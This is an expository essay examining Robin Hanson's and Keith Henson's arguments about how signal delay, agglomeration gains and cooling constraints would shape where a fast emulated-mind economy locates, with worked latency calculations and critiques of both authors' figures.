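# Communication delay, the gains from clustering, and whether AI economies would stay near Earth

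## The question and the concepts it needs

Nearly all the energy and matter in the solar system lies outside Earth, most of it in the Sun. Many writers on the far future have concluded that an economy run by machines, which need neither air nor food, would soon move out to where those resources are. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects such an economy to stay on Earth, at least at first. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he describes artificial minds that typically think about a thousand times faster than humans and live in a few dense cities. One of his reasons is that a fast mind experiences more time while a signal or a ship is on its way. A seven-month flight to Mars would feel like nearly six centuries to a mind running at a thousand times human speed. Distance therefore hinders such an economy more than a human one. The question is whether this disadvantage is large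 enough, and lasts long enough, to outweigh the benefits of the resources in space.

Hanson's artificial minds are brain emulations, or ems, which are computer models of particular human brains that behave as those brains would. To make one, engineers would scan a brain, record the features and connections of its cells, and run a model that processes signals in the same way. In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson says people could talk with a good enough em and convince it to do useful jobs. Factories could then make workers as fast as they make computers, which is why he expects very fast growth. He suggests that the economy's doubling time, the time it takes to double its output, would be about a month, compared with roughly fifteen years for the industrial economy.

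Much of the reasoning about distance applies to fast minds of any design. An AI system not copied from a brain would face the same signal delays, though they might hinder it less.

### Speed, distance and waiting

A mind's speed-up is how many times faster than a human it runs, and a kilo-em is an em with a speed-up of 1,000. Subjective time is time as the mind experiences it, equal to clock time multiplied by the speed-up. A kilo-em experiences almost seventeen minutes in one second of clock time, and nearly three years in a day. Hanson thinks ems could plausibly run anywhere from a million times slower than humans to a million times faster, with the cost of running an em roughly proportional to its speed.

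The case for such high speeds starts from how slowly nerves carry signals. In *Scales*, a chapter of the same book, Hanson writes that human neuron fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals on electronic circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light. That is more than a million times faster than in the fastest nerve fibre. An emulated brain would also have to compute which signals to send, so fast wiring alone is not enough to produce the speed-up.

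Latency is the delay between sending a signal and its arrival or, where stated, the return of an answer. For a fast mind the quantity that matters is the delay in its own time:

subjective wait for an answer = speed-up × 2 × distance ÷ signal speed

The factor of 2 covers the question's trip out and the answer's trip back. If a kilo-em has a colleague 15 km away and signals travel at the speed of light in empty space, about 300,000 km per second, the 30 km round trip takes 0.1 milliseconds of clock time, or 0.1 seconds of subjective time at the kilo-em's speedup of 1,000. Hanson had put the fastest human reaction time at about a tenth of a second in a 2012 talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, so the kilo-em would hardly notice the delay. His limit of 15 km for comfortable kilo-em meetings comes from this calculation. Light travels about a third slower in glass fibre, which raises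 the subjective delay to 0.15 seconds, and real networks add time for switching and processing.

For a given acceptable wait, the formula fixes the product of speed and distance, so either one can be reduced to keep the delay within that limit. In the blog post *Fast Em Bosses*, Hanson points out that for any distance between conversation partners, there is a speed above which the delay becomes noticeable and disruptive. Ems who want to deal with a wide circle of others can therefore run more slowly, and he expects top speeds to fall as cities grow.

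The size of the cluster depends on how long a wait is acceptable, which is a judgement. Hanson wrote that post partly in reply to Keith Henson, an engineer and early campaigner for space settlement, who makes a similar argument in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*. Henson allows a round trip of two subjective seconds, about what people will put up with on a telephone line. Minds running a million times faster than humans could then be up to 300 metres apart. Hanson's limit of a tenth of a second is twenty times shorter, so it would put the same minds within 15 metres of each other.

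Communication delay matters even to a mind that never gets bored. Idle hardware still costs its owner money, and a team that pauses for every answer finishes later than a rival team whose members are close together. A mind with other work can do it while waiting, much as people once did between letters. Delay does the most harm where each step depends on the reply to the last one, as in a negotiation or the joint design of a machine. *Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, an essay of about 2011 on the online forum LessWrong, calculated that light would seem to travel at 300 metres per second to a mind sped up a million-fold, and concluded that civilisations would grow inwards rather than outwards. Several commenters replied that a machine could simply wait, or switch itself off until the answer came. They were right if the argument rests on boredom, but waiting would still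 lose the machine's owner time and money.

Latency differs from bandwidth, which is how much data a link carries per second. The LessWrong essay estimated that a mind stored in 10<sup>14</sup> bytes would need about ten seconds to cross the Atlantic even with all the fibre capacity of the time, which a kilo-em would experience as close to three hours. The light carrying the first byte would arrive in a few hundredths of a second. Laying more cable would shorten the ten seconds, but it can't make that light travel faster.

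### Why firms and workers crowd together

Delay makes a scattered economy expensive to run only if its members gain from dealing with one another. "Agglomeration economies" is economists' term for the productivity gains that firms and workers get from being near many others. Hanson calls them gains from clumping. *The Economics of Urban Density* (2020), by the urban economists Gilles Duranton and Diego Puga, sorts the mechanisms behind these gains into sharing, matching and learning.

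Sharing means that many firms use something too expensive for one firm to keep to itself. A large city can support an airport, a supplier of a rare component and a pool of trained workers that many employers draw on. Matching improves when more employers and workers are within reach, because a specialist is more likely to find a job that uses the specialism and a buyer is more likely to find the right seller. Learning happens when people meet and pass on skills and new ways of doing business. Duranton and Puga report that economists broadly agree on how much density raises productivity, but that the evidence on how much each mechanism contributes is much weaker.

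That gap matters more for ems than for people, because the mechanisms depend on different kinds of closeness. Ems who learn from each other by talking need low latency. An employer looking for the right em could have a copy sent over a link, so bandwidth may matter more than distance for matching. Sharing a cooling plant requires the hardware to be in one place. A study of human cities measures all of these together, because a human worker's body and mind have to be in the same place.

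Congestion costs are the losses that grow with a city's size, such as traffic, crowding and expensive land, and they offset some of the gains from clustering. As a city grows, land becomes more expensive and builders build taller, which raises the cost of each square metre of floor space. Residents who want cheaper homes move further out and travel longer on busier roads. Density also increases exposure to pollution and disease. A city stops growing when these losses catch up with the gains. Duranton and Puga note that researchers have studied the losses much less than the gains. In Hanson's model of the em city, ems would avoid some of these losses, especially commuting. Their hardware would still produce waste heat, which is harder to remove when machines are packed closer together.

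### Three claims about where the economy sits

It is easy to run together three statements that need separate support:

- Fast minds cluster, so that most of them run on hardware in a few dense places.
- The cluster is near Earth.
- The cluster stays near Earth.

The delay formula doesn't refer to Earth, so kilo-ems within 15 km of one another would converse equally well in Nevada, in orbit or beside Mercury. The case for a cluster near Earth also depends on history, because factories, power plants, suppliers and customers are already here and newcomers gain by joining them. Hanson (2020), in *We Colonize The Sun First*, writes that for centuries the gains from clumping have been very important and the economy has spent only a few percent of its income on energy, cooling and raw materials. He adds that human bodies are fragile and suited to Earth. While these conditions hold, he expects activity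 beyond Earth to be a small part of the total.

Hanson expects the cluster to start near Earth but not to stay there permanently. Robots or ems would find space much easier than humans do, and continued growth would eventually use up what Earth can supply, with energy running short well before materials. He thinks most activity would then move close to the Sun.

How long an economy must remain near Earth to count as staying depends on whether time is measured in human years or as ems experience it. In the *Introduction*, Hanson suggests that the em era might last only a year or two, which typical ems would experience as millennia. An em economy could thus remain on Earth for what its residents experience as millennia and still leave within a few human years. Hanson's 2020 essay puts the exhaustion of Earth at least several centuries away at recent rates of growth, but an em economy could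 reach that limit very early if it doubled much faster. Twenty doublings take three hundred years if each takes fifteen years, and twenty months if each takes one month.

The claims are also about where most activity is, so a few departures do not refute them. One commenter on the LessWrong essay objected that somebody would almost certainly expand beyond Earth, whatever the majority preferred, and that those who left would dominate the long run. That may well be true, but it bears more on who eventually holds the distant resources than on where most of the economy is in its early years. Hanson's own test is when the economy off Earth becomes larger than the economy on it.

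"Near Earth" also needs defining, because an economy that filled low Earth orbit with computers would have moved off Earth's land with little change in communication delay. Two computers on Earth's surface can be up to about 20,000 km apart, measured along the ground. Low Earth orbit reaches up to about 2,000 km above the ground, so a satellite passing over a city may be closer to it than the next continent is, although only for minutes. The Moon is about 384,000 km away and the Sun about 150 million km. For a kilo-em on the ground, the wait for an answer ranges from a few seconds for a satellite overhead to more than eleven days for a site near the Sun.

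Distance in kilometres is also a poor guide to the cost of moving goods. Hanson says that by "closer" he means ease of transport. By that measure, low orbit is much further from a factory than its altitude suggests, because every kilogram has to be launched by rocket. Machinery can therefore be hard to move to a site that messages reach quickly.

### What is at stake for land, and what can count as evidence

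Clustering matters to people who own land. A city in which no two residents were more than 15 km apart would cover at most about 180 square kilometres, roughly three times the area of Manhattan. If the em economy fits into a handful of such cities, most land might be used much as before. In Hanson's picture, humans live far from the em cities on the returns from their investments, and in the 2012 talk he predicts that real estate and other property in human hands would become very valuable even as human wages collapsed. But even a compact city needs power, cooling water and raw materials, and an economy that stays on Earth draws them from the planet where humans live, which could affect anyone who wants to keep a farm or a forest as it is.

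No one has built an emulation of a human brain. Hanson says it would take scans of brain tissue at fine spatial and chemical resolution, good models of every type of brain cell, and plentiful, fast and highly parallel computers. Until all of these exist, every test of his argument is indirect, and some of the available tests are much stronger than others.

Signal delay is the most certain part of the argument, since anyone can calculate it from the speed of light. Its economic cost is harder to establish. Henson points to automated trading, where firms have moved their computers into Manhattan buildings near where the internet's cables enter the city, because a few microseconds determine who trades first. This is good evidence that companies pay for closeness when delay loses them money. But trading is an extreme case, because far more of the reward goes to whoever is first than in most work.

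Studies of human cities offer decades of measurements, but all of them describe workers with bodies to house and move. The AI industry resembles an AI economy more closely in some respects. Its companies already choose sites for training, which means making an AI model, and for inference, which means running the finished model to get answers. Some are also considering orbital data centres, which are satellites carrying computing hardware, powered by sunlight and cooled by radiating heat. Their choices and cost estimates show what today's builders will give up for cheap power or a short connection to users, but those users are mostly humans, who do not notice a delay of a few hundredths of a second.

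## Why Hanson expects emulations to crowd into a few hot cities

Hanson expects em cities to be far larger than human ones because ems would rarely need to commute. In his account, traffic is the main limit on the size of human cities. He relies on studies in which doubling a city's population raises output per person by about 10% and the cost of congestion per person by 34%. Congestion costs are much smaller than output at first, so a city can grow for a long time before the added congestion cancels out the added output. If residents could meet without travelling, that point would come much later.

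An em can cross a city over a communication line, but most meetings don't require it, because ems can meet in virtual reality while the hardware that runs each of them stays where it is. Hanson says ems slower than kilo-ems can deal fully with anyone in the city this way, but faster ones begin to notice the delay on calls to the far side. Urban economists give mobility a similar role in human cities. *Cities as Labour Markets*, a working paper from New York University's Marron Institute, argues that a larger labour market makes a city more productive only as long as growth doesn't break it up into separate markets. Virtual meetings would keep an em city's labour market whole as long as ems are close enough to talk comfortably.

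### From many cities to a few

How people are spread across towns and cities of different sizes gives a rough measure of whether larger ones have an advantage. In the farming era, most people lived in communities of about a thousand. For any given town size in that era, towns twice as large held only about 75% as many people in total. In rich countries today the two totals are about equal, so cities of two million together hold roughly as many people as cities of one million.

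Hanson thinks virtual meetings could shift population towards the largest cities, and a modest shift would be enough to put most people there. Suppose cities come in eleven sizes, each double the one before, from 10,000 people to about ten million. If the cities of each size together hold a third more people than those one size smaller, the three largest sizes hold 60% of everyone. Hanson even suggests that most ems might live in a handful of huge, dense cities, or in just one.

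In *A City Is A Village Of Villages*, Hanson estimates that an em community would have about a trillion members. Forager bands had about thirty, farming villages about a thousand and modern cities about a million, so each era's typical community has been roughly the square of the last. Two jumps are a thin basis for a forecast, but Hanson had already reached a similar figure on other grounds, because ems need little space and travel congestion would limit them less. He also concedes that the pattern can't continue for long. Squaring a trillion would take about forty doublings, and past eras lasted seven to ten.

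Crime and disease also grow with a city's size, but Hanson expects ems to suffer less from both because well-designed computers can be secure. His colleague Bryan Caplan, also an economist, asks in *Hanson's Predictions* why computer viruses would not harm ems as germs harm people. Hanson replies in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* by pointing to techniques such as operating-system cores that engineers can prove secure. The dispute matters for city size because malicious software can spread wherever minds are in constant contact, and if the defences failed, it would replace traffic as a drawback of crowding.

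### How fast an em would run

An em's running cost is roughly proportional to its speed, so a subjective hour of its thinking costs about the same at any speed. A kilo-em, which runs a thousand times as fast as a human, uses a thousand times the resources for a thousandth of the time. This is because brains carry out a vast number of slow operations in parallel, which leaves engineers plenty of room to speed up an emulation with electronic parts.

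Above perhaps a million times human speed, Hanson expects each extra 1% of speed to add more than 1% to the cost, and he guesses that no em could run faster than about a billion times human speed at any price. Very slow ems would also pay a premium, since their owners have to store the whole mind however little it thinks. Over the wide range in between, cost gives little reason to prefer one speed to another, so the choice depends on what the em is for. Hanson lists seven considerations:

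- An em that controls a body or a machine has to react about as quickly as that body or machine moves. Small things move fast, so an em running a microscopic factory would be fast, while one steering a supertanker could be slow.
- Ems who often talk to each other benefit from having similar speeds, which would make speeds bunch around a few common standards. Those who deal mainly with humans would run at close to human speed.
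- Delay makes conversation awkward for fast ems who are far apart.
- Faster ems are attractive for a project that would otherwise last a large part of the economy's doubling time, or that is racing a competitor.
- In a negotiation or an argument, the faster mind can out-think the slower one. Leaders would therefore tend to be faster than the ems they lead.
- One fast em can do two closely linked tasks that two slower ems would have to keep discussing. Against this, its skills will fit each task less well, and it loses time in switching between them.
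- An em can sleep and relax at very high speed, so that it is away from its work only briefly.

Communication delay is the only item on the list that counts against running emulations fast in general. Some jobs call for slower emulations, to match a slow machine or a human customer, but most of the other considerations favour running faster.

Hanson gets the figure of a thousand by combining these pressures with the length of a career. In an io9 interview, *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he says that minds become fragile with experience and can't easily adapt to new conditions, which would limit an em's useful career to perhaps several centuries of subjective time. An em that ran too slowly would see its job change before its career ended. He suggests that a typical office worker might run about a thousand times faster than a human, so that a career fits into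 one doubling of the economy. At that speed, an em experiences about 83 subjective years in a month of clock time. Fitting a two-century career into a month would require running about 2,400 times faster than a human.

*Variations*, the chapter of *The Age of Em* on how the em world would change over time, puts the common em speed between 250 and 4,000 times human speed. Hanson's limit for comfortable meetings is 15 km for a kilo-em, which runs at a thousand times human speed. The limit would be 60 km at the slowest of these speeds and less than 4 km at the fastest, so how compact a city has to be is very uncertain.

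The career argument depends heavily on how fast the economy grows. Caplan, reviewing the book for Econlib, calls monthly doubling its craziest claim and writes that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. Doubling the growth rate would shorten the economy's doubling time from about fifteen years to seven or eight. An em could then fit 83 years of experience into one doubling time by running only about eleven times faster than a human, and could talk comfortably with others well over a thousand kilometres away. Races between firms and the advantages of fast managers might still lead ems to run faster. But if Caplan is right about growth, the career argument no longer implies that an em economy must be compact.

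The first ems would run at close to human speed, but most would soon move to the much faster common standard. *Variations* suggests that typical speeds may then slowly decline as cities spread. Communication would also become more expensive relative to computing, which would reduce travel and the distances between people at a meeting.

### Life at the centre and at the edge

A central site has more residents nearby than a site at the edge of the city, so ems who need quick answers from many others will pay more for it. Hanson places faster ems and those with closely connected tasks at the centre. He expects popular speeds to differ by a factor of about eight, and thinks cities may divide into regions for different speeds. An em eight times faster than a kilo-em can meet comfortably with others up to a little less than 2 km away. At the next popular speed, the limit is about 230 metres.

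The very fastest ems, however, would often be on the outskirts. One possible reason is that the same arithmetic gives a limit of only 15 metres at a million times human speed, so a central location would bring an em few extra conversation partners. It could assemble its team somewhere cheaper and lose little.

High rents would also shape the buildings. According to *Infrastructure*, another chapter of the book, em cities would extend higher and deeper at the centre, as human cities do, and owners there would pay extra for hardware that fits more computing into each cubic metre. Lighter devices would go on the upper floors because they need less support. Builders would work quickly with modular units and tie neighbouring buildings into a lattice that resists the wind. The buildings would not last as long as ours, which makes sense if the economy outgrows them within months.

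Goods would still have to travel physically, and to a fast mind they would seem to move very slowly. Hanson concludes that ems would make things close to where they use them, and that slow transport would have the effect of "hugely discouraging space travel". The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, gives the example of a hypersonic airliner that crosses the United States in an hour, a trip that would last about forty subjective days for a kilo-em.

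An em would rarely need to board an airliner, because it could send its mind over a link if suitable hardware was waiting at the other end. Machines and materials have to make the journey, but they don't experience it. Slow transport makes freight less valuable because the economy grows while the goods are in transit. Alexander mentions this in passing when he writes that long-distance trade would be rare because goods might be nearly worthless by the time they arrived.

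If the em economy doubles every month, it will be 128 times larger by the end of a seven-month voyage to Mars. A machine sent there would have to earn enough to make up for missing that growth, because its owner could have put it to work at home and invested the proceeds. An economy that doubles every fifteen years would grow by less than 3% during the same voyage.

Faster ships could remove most of the penalty, because it depends strongly on the length of the journey. A commenter on *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson's reply to the Econlib review, argued that ems would put great effort into better transport, such as fusion rockets or sails pushed by lasers. The commenter estimated that an industry starting at the scale of today's cement production and doubling every month could surround the Sun with thin solar cells in about two years. If ships became ten times faster, a Mars voyage would take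 three weeks, during which the economy would grow by a factor of only about 1.6. Hanson's claim about space travel is therefore strongest early in the em era, before anyone has built such ships, which is consistent with his later argument that most activity would eventually move close to the Sun.

### Half the city is pipes

Computers packed closely together produce a lot of heat in a small space. Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, expects pipes for cooling fluid to fill about half the volume of a future computing city. He starts from the physical limit that a computer must release a minimum amount of heat for every bit of information it erases. Ordinary computers erase many bits in every operation. A reversible computer rarely erases any, so it can use far less energy, and the slower it runs, the fewer bits it erases per operation.

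Hanson expected reversible designs to become standard after about 2035. Their owners would have to decide how slowly to run each processor. Suppose a city has N processors, each running at speed s. Together they perform N × s operations in a given time. Each processor costs p to own for that time, and q × s² for energy and cooling. Dividing the total cost by the number of operations gives the cost of one operation:

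cost per operation = p/s + q × s

Running processors slower reduces the cost of energy but gets less work out of expensive hardware. The total cost is lowest when the owner spends half the budget on hardware and half on energy and cooling. An owner who wants a faster em can still run each processor at its cheapest speed and use more of them.

Hanson thinks future cities could generate and deliver energy compactly, for example with thorium reactors and superconducting cables, but he sees no compact way to remove heat on a large scale. The best method is to push cool fluid past the hardware, and most of the expense is in the pipes and the space they occupy. The estimate that cooling would take up half the volume is rough. It is inferred from cooling's half of the budget, which assumes that a given sum buys about as much space in pipes as in computers, so it indicates only that cooling would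 be a major use of space.

Hanson argues that a branching system of pipes could cool even a large city. A city's heat comes from its whole volume, which grows as the cube of its width, but cooling fluid enters and leaves through its surface, which grows only as the square. Large pipes would feed smaller ones until cool fluid reached nearly every point, and a matching system would carry the hot fluid out. With this design, each doubling of the city's volume adds the same fixed amount to the share of space that pipes take up. The economic value of a city grows faster than its volume, so a larger city could afford the extra plumbing.

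Some readers of Hanson's blog noticed that if the pipes' share of a city rises by a fixed amount with every doubling, it must eventually reach 100%, leaving no room for computers. A reply under Hanson's later post *City Travel Scaling* was that engineers can also change other things, such as the pressure in the pipes, so that costs keep rising slowly without the pipes filling the city. In the post itself, Hanson disagrees with the physicist Geoffrey West, who attributes large animals' slower metabolism to the limits of their internal piping. An animal's energy use rises roughly as the three-quarter power of its mass, so doubling its mass cuts the energy it uses per kilogram by about 16%. If em cities faced the same limit, larger ones would have to compute less in each cubic metre. Hanson thinks evolution never found the better designs that engineers now know.

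The coolant might enter as a slurry of ice and water and leave close to boiling. Because melting ice absorbs a lot of heat, a slurry that is half ice can carry away about 40% more heat per kilogram than water that starts at freezing point. Hardware that heats water almost to boiling is itself about that hot, which is why Hanson describes em cities as hot as well as dense. *Infrastructure* adds that the temperatures, pressures and chemicals inside could be toxic to humans, who would then have to stay out of most of the city.

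A city 15 km across and one kilometre tall has a volume of about 177 cubic kilometres. If pipes fill half of it and a trillion ems live there, each em has about 90 litres, roughly the size of a large rucksack, for its hardware and its share of structure, power supply and factories. Hanson's figures for population, meeting distance and cooling are compatible only if hardware becomes that compact, or if the city is taller or wider.

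Hanson's conclusion about cooling applies only to places near large reservoirs of cool air or water. This condition favours coasts, rivers and cold climates on Earth, whereas his account of traffic and speed doesn't favour any particular place. Satellites don't meet the condition because they have no air or water around them to carry their heat away.

### What delay does in the model

Hanson expects ems to gather in huge cities because, in his model, they gain from dealing with a great many others and travel no longer makes those dealings expensive. People sometimes shorten his argument to the claim that signal delay causes em cities, but delay alone would divide the population into many small clusters, and faster residents would form smaller ones. Within a city, delay limits how fast ems can run if they want to talk to others across it, so they have a reason to slow down as the city spreads.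 Delay also makes central sites more valuable.

Delay still helps explain why ems would live in cities at all, which readers of Hanson's blog questioned. They asked why ems would not scatter if they can work together over communication lines. Caplan raises a similar doubt. He notes that telecommuting has so far done little to change the size of cities, but asks whether virtual beings would lose most of their social reasons for living close together.

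Hanson argued that communication is a form of transport, and that ems have a reason to cluster as long as reaching nearby ems costs less, including delay. He also argued that ems would gain from physical interaction, and that tightly clustered data centres already are cities. He answered Caplan that virtual reality is a nearly perfect substitute for meeting in person "at least at close distances", but that fast ems can notice delay across a city. He added that perhaps 20% of ems would do physical tasks, and that all ems would live in hardware that somebody has to supply and maintain.

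The reply about delay holds only for fast ems. An em running at ten times human speed could comfortably meet others 1,500 km away, so only the physical gains and the cost of data links would keep it in a city. Past experience gives Hanson some support. Glaeser (2010) observes in *Agglomeration Economics* that cities have become more important even though transport and communication have become cheaper. But the humans in those cities still had good reasons to meet in person, because a telephone call is a poor substitute for many kinds of meeting. Ems with nearly perfect virtual meetings would have fewer such reasons, so their clustering would depend more on the physical gains.

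### Markets, rules and minds that need to talk

Hanson acknowledges that much could go wrong with the forecast. In a passage Alexander quotes, he expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and for at least 10% overall.

One of those assumptions is a competitive economy with little regulation. Hanson told io9 that he chose it partly because such cases are easier to analyse. In his review, Caplan replies that even the friendliest governments impose many hurdles, that zoning alone could stop very fast growth, and that key resources and good locations would run short. Hanson answers that such obstacles probably delayed farming and industry too, but didn't prevent them. If most governments were cautious about ems, he says, the em economy would grow in the few places that moved quickly, and those places would soon dominate the world.

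If that is right, strict rules in most countries would concentrate ems more, because they would crowd into whichever places allowed them. Those places might not have the best supply of cool water or the most room to grow, and their neighbours could resist. Hanson has suggested that some human cities may have stopped growing because nearby nations don't want their own cities to lose business to them. Inside the city, he would replace central zoning with auctions, which would also need a government's approval. Firms would bid for combinations of land and utilities, so that a builder could secure a site, its power and its cooling together.

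Hanson also assumes that ems remain much like people, with meetings, teams and bosses. Caplan expects employers to copy the most docile and "robot-like" humans they can find. Alexander expects them to alter em minds until workers can think only about their task. Hanson replies to Caplan that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, he accuses Alexander of failing to see people devoted to their work as fully human. Personality matters less to the shape of a city than how often one mind needs an answer from another, because even docile engineers have to agree on a design with other engineers.

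In Hanson's account, much of the work ems do requires little communication with outsiders. Short-lived copies do most of the work, and many of them exist for about a subjective hour to finish one task. Firms that need many workers would copy whole teams, whose members mostly socialise with each other. A very fast em, or a small team of them, might spend a subjective lifetime writing a single piece of software. Teams like these could work in one building wherever there was power and cooling. The benefits that justify a giant city would have to come from dealings between teams, shared suppliers and physical work, and Hanson has no direct way to measure how much those would be worth to ems.

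Hanson assumes human-like minds because he expected emulations to arrive while other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human ability. AI has since advanced much faster than he expected, so the first fast minds may well not be copies of people. He also assumes that engineers could make only small changes to an emulation, because they would not understand the brain well enough to reorganise it. Engineers have more freedom with an AI system they design themselves. They could combine in one system tasks that two emulations would have to discuss, which would reduce the need for quick answers from elsewhere.

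## How distance and speed turn into waiting time

A mind running a thousand times faster than a human waits for messages as a human would if everything were a thousand times further away. Hanson made this point in the magazine Extropy in 1994, writing that delays would make Earth feel bigger to fast emulations and make settling space look slower and more forbidding. To an emulation running at that speed, the delay in reaching a satellite 550 km overhead feels as long as the delay in reaching something 550,000 km away, well past the Moon, feels to a human.

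The table lists how long a mind would wait, in its own time, for an answer from various places if signals traveled at the speed of light in empty space and the other party replied at once. The Mars distances come from NASA's *Mars Fact Sheet*, and those for the Moon and the Sun come from UNLV's astronomy page *Earth-Moon system*.

| Where the answer comes from | Distance | Human speed | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
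|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across a city | 15 km | 0.1 milliseconds | 0.1 seconds | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| Low Earth orbit, overhead | 550 km | 3.7 milliseconds | 3.7 seconds | 1 hour |
| Far side of Earth | 20,000 km | 0.13 seconds | 2.2 minutes | 1.5 days |
| Moon | 384,400 km | 2.6 seconds | 43 minutes | 30 days |
| Mars at its nearest | 55.7 million km | 6.2 minutes | 4.3 days | 12 years |
| Sun | 149.6 million km | 17 minutes | 11.5 days | 32 years |
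| Mars at its farthest | 401.3 million km | 45 minutes | 31 days | 85 years |

A satellite 550 km up crosses the sky in about twelve minutes, which a kilo-em on the ground would experience as more than eight days. During that time, the kilo-em's wait for an answer from the satellite would fall from 18 seconds to 3.7 and then rise again, but it would always be much shorter than the wait for an answer from the far side of Earth. An answer from the Moon takes nineteen times as long as one from the far side of Earth.

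Real links on the ground are slower than the table assumes. Signals travel through ordinary glass fibre at 200,000 km per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft-backed research team builds hollow-core cable with lowest signal loss*. At that speed, a kilo-em would wait 3.3 minutes for an answer from the far side of Earth, and Hanson's 15 km distance for comfortable meetings would shrink to 10 km. Physics World reports that data could travel up to 45% faster in newer hollow fibres, which carry light mostly through air. A 45% gain would recover nearly all of the lost speed.

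Switching equipment adds further delay. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated in *Fermi Paradox and Transcension* (2012) that an internet router of the time held each packet of data for about 0.1 milliseconds. A kilo-em would experience that as a tenth of a second, the most delay Hanson allows for a comfortable meeting. A city of kilo-ems would need much faster switches, or direct links between the buildings that exchange the most data.

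### Henson's city in the deep ocean

In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, Keith Henson worked out how many fast minds could live within easy talking distance of each other. He treats the brain as a machine running at about 200 cycles per second, so hardware running at 200 million cycles per second, which is slow by modern standards, would be a million times faster. He expects people to go as fast as they can, because intelligence attracts mates and thinking fast is part of seeming intelligent.

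Henson's limit of two subjective seconds keeps such minds within 300 metres of each other, so he puts his community on the surface of a sphere 300 metres across, which has an area of about 283,000 square metres. The engineer Eric Drexler estimated that each mind's computer would be about as big as a coffee cup, which Henson rounds to a cube 10 cm on a side. A single layer of cubes holds 100 minds per square metre, or about 28 million in all.

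Each mind draws 20 kilowatts, a thousand times the 20 watts of a human brain. Henson assumes the hardware is a thousand times more efficient than the brain, so each mind runs a million times faster. He puts the community's total power at 540 gigawatts, although his inputs give about 565. One litre of water per second flowing past each mind would carry off the heat while warming by about 5°C. The whole community would need 28,000 cubic metres of water per second, more than the average flow of the Mississippi, so Henson places the community in the deep ocean.

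Each tenfold speed-up cuts Henson's population a hundredfold, because the sphere has to be a tenth as wide and so has a hundredth of the surface. At 100,000 times human speed the community could have 2.8 billion members, but at 100 million times it could have only 2,800. Henson calls this a "physics-enforced oligarchy", in which people might want to leave a crowded, slow community for a small, fast one.

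The hundredfold rule holds for a single layer of minds or a city of fixed height, but not for a solid ball of minds, because volume shrinks with the cube of the width. If minds filled half of Henson's sphere and Hanson's cooling pipes filled the rest, the population would be about seven billion instead of 28 million, and each tenfold speed-up would cut it a thousandfold. Seven billion minds at 20 kilowatts each would use about seven times as much energy as humanity does now. If the cooling water warmed by only 5°C, it would have to enter through the entire surface at 25 metres per second, leaving no room for it to flow out. Hanson's mixture of ice and water, leaving close to boiling, would absorb nearly thirty times as much heat per kilogram and reduce the flow to a manageable speed, but the minds would still need the same amount of power.

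Henson's figures for longer distances contain mistakes. He says that, at a million times human speed, a round-trip message would seem to take three days to the far side of Earth, two months to the Moon and 2,169 years to the far side of Earth's orbit. The correct figures are a day and a half, one month and about 63 years. The first two are twice what they should be, as if he had counted the return trip twice, and the third is 34 times too large. He repeated all three in *Upload/Download*, a mailing-list post (Henson, 2024). The mistakes don't affect his 300-metre sphere, but they do affect his argument about the solar system. He thought two thousand years was a long time for a single political community to wait for a reply, but 63 years is within a human lifetime.

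### How long a pause is too long

Henson's two-second limit would let kilo-ems talk across 300 km, about the distance from Boston to New York, while Hanson's limit would allow only 15 km. The difference in population is even larger, because a sphere a twentieth as wide has a four-hundredth of the surface area. Henson's community of 28 million would have only about 70,000 members under Hanson's limit.

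The stricter limit makes sense for minds that share a virtual room and react to each other's movements. Hanson notes that an em whose virtual body goes too far from its brain reacts late to what happens around it. Conversation and instruction can work with longer delays, and research for space missions gives some evidence of how long.

In *Communication delay increases procedure time and instructor task load* (Yeam, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a surgeon taught eight students over video to stitch a wound. Four students had the ordinary delay of a video call, about 0.4 seconds, and four had a delay of four seconds. The students with the longer delay took 1,471 seconds on average to finish five stitches, compared with 791 for the others. Most of the difference came early, and by the fifth stitch it was no longer statistically significant. The quality of the work didn't differ significantly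 either, although a trial this small could easily miss a real difference. The longer delay frustrated the instructor much more than it did the students.

The 0.4-second group managed with four times the delay that Hanson allows. Yeam and colleagues also cite earlier research in which delays above about 0.7 seconds made remotely guided surgery worse. If that is the round-trip delay, it corresponds to two kilo-ems about 100 km apart. ESA's *Enabling effective communication for human space exploration beyond Low Earth Orbit* suggests that when delays last only a few seconds, people may keep their normal conversational habits and so talk over each other. Kilo-ems could probably work together at well over 15 km, but at 300 km they might have to learn to take turns speaking.

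### Conversation, culture and a single mind

In his 2012 reply to Henson, *Henson On Ems* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson thought the 10 cm cube could be far off but found the rest of the calculation reasonable, given its assumptions. He rejected those assumptions. He argued that ems don't reproduce through sex, so competition would favour those who spent little effort on attracting mates. He also argued that a million times the speed should cost a million times as much, so most ems couldn't afford it, however attractive it may be.

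The point about cost applies best to speed bought for show. A subjective hour costs about the same over a wide range of speeds, so a sped-up em paid by the subjective hour would both earn and spend faster. Its speed would then depend on the job, as in Hanson's account of how ems choose their speeds.

Hanson also objects that the distance over which people can talk easily has rarely determined the size of a city or a culture. Cultures held together in the past when messages took weeks, and many separate cultures exist today even though people can talk across the world almost instantly. City size has depended more on how far people can commute in an hour. He accepts that ems might have some unit of organisation as large as the range over which they can talk easily, but he expects them to have important dealings beyond it.

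If a society can hold together while waiting four weeks for an answer, kilo-ems could keep one culture across a distance of about 360 million km. That range includes the Sun, and Mars for most of its orbit. Minds a million times faster than humans could keep one culture across Earth and almost as far as the Moon. *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* compares Earth at that speed to the Roman Empire and to the United States before the telegraph, and predicts that cultures would drift apart. But Rome governed its empire for centuries with similar delays, so the comparison supports Hanson at least as well as it supports that prediction.

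*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) argues that a civilisation splits into distinct cultures when messages take longer to cross it than its technology and culture take to change. If em culture changed noticeably every subjective decade, kilo-ems throughout the inner solar system could share one culture. Minds a million times faster than humans could share one across Earth and the Moon, but they would wait at least twelve subjective years for an answer from Mars.

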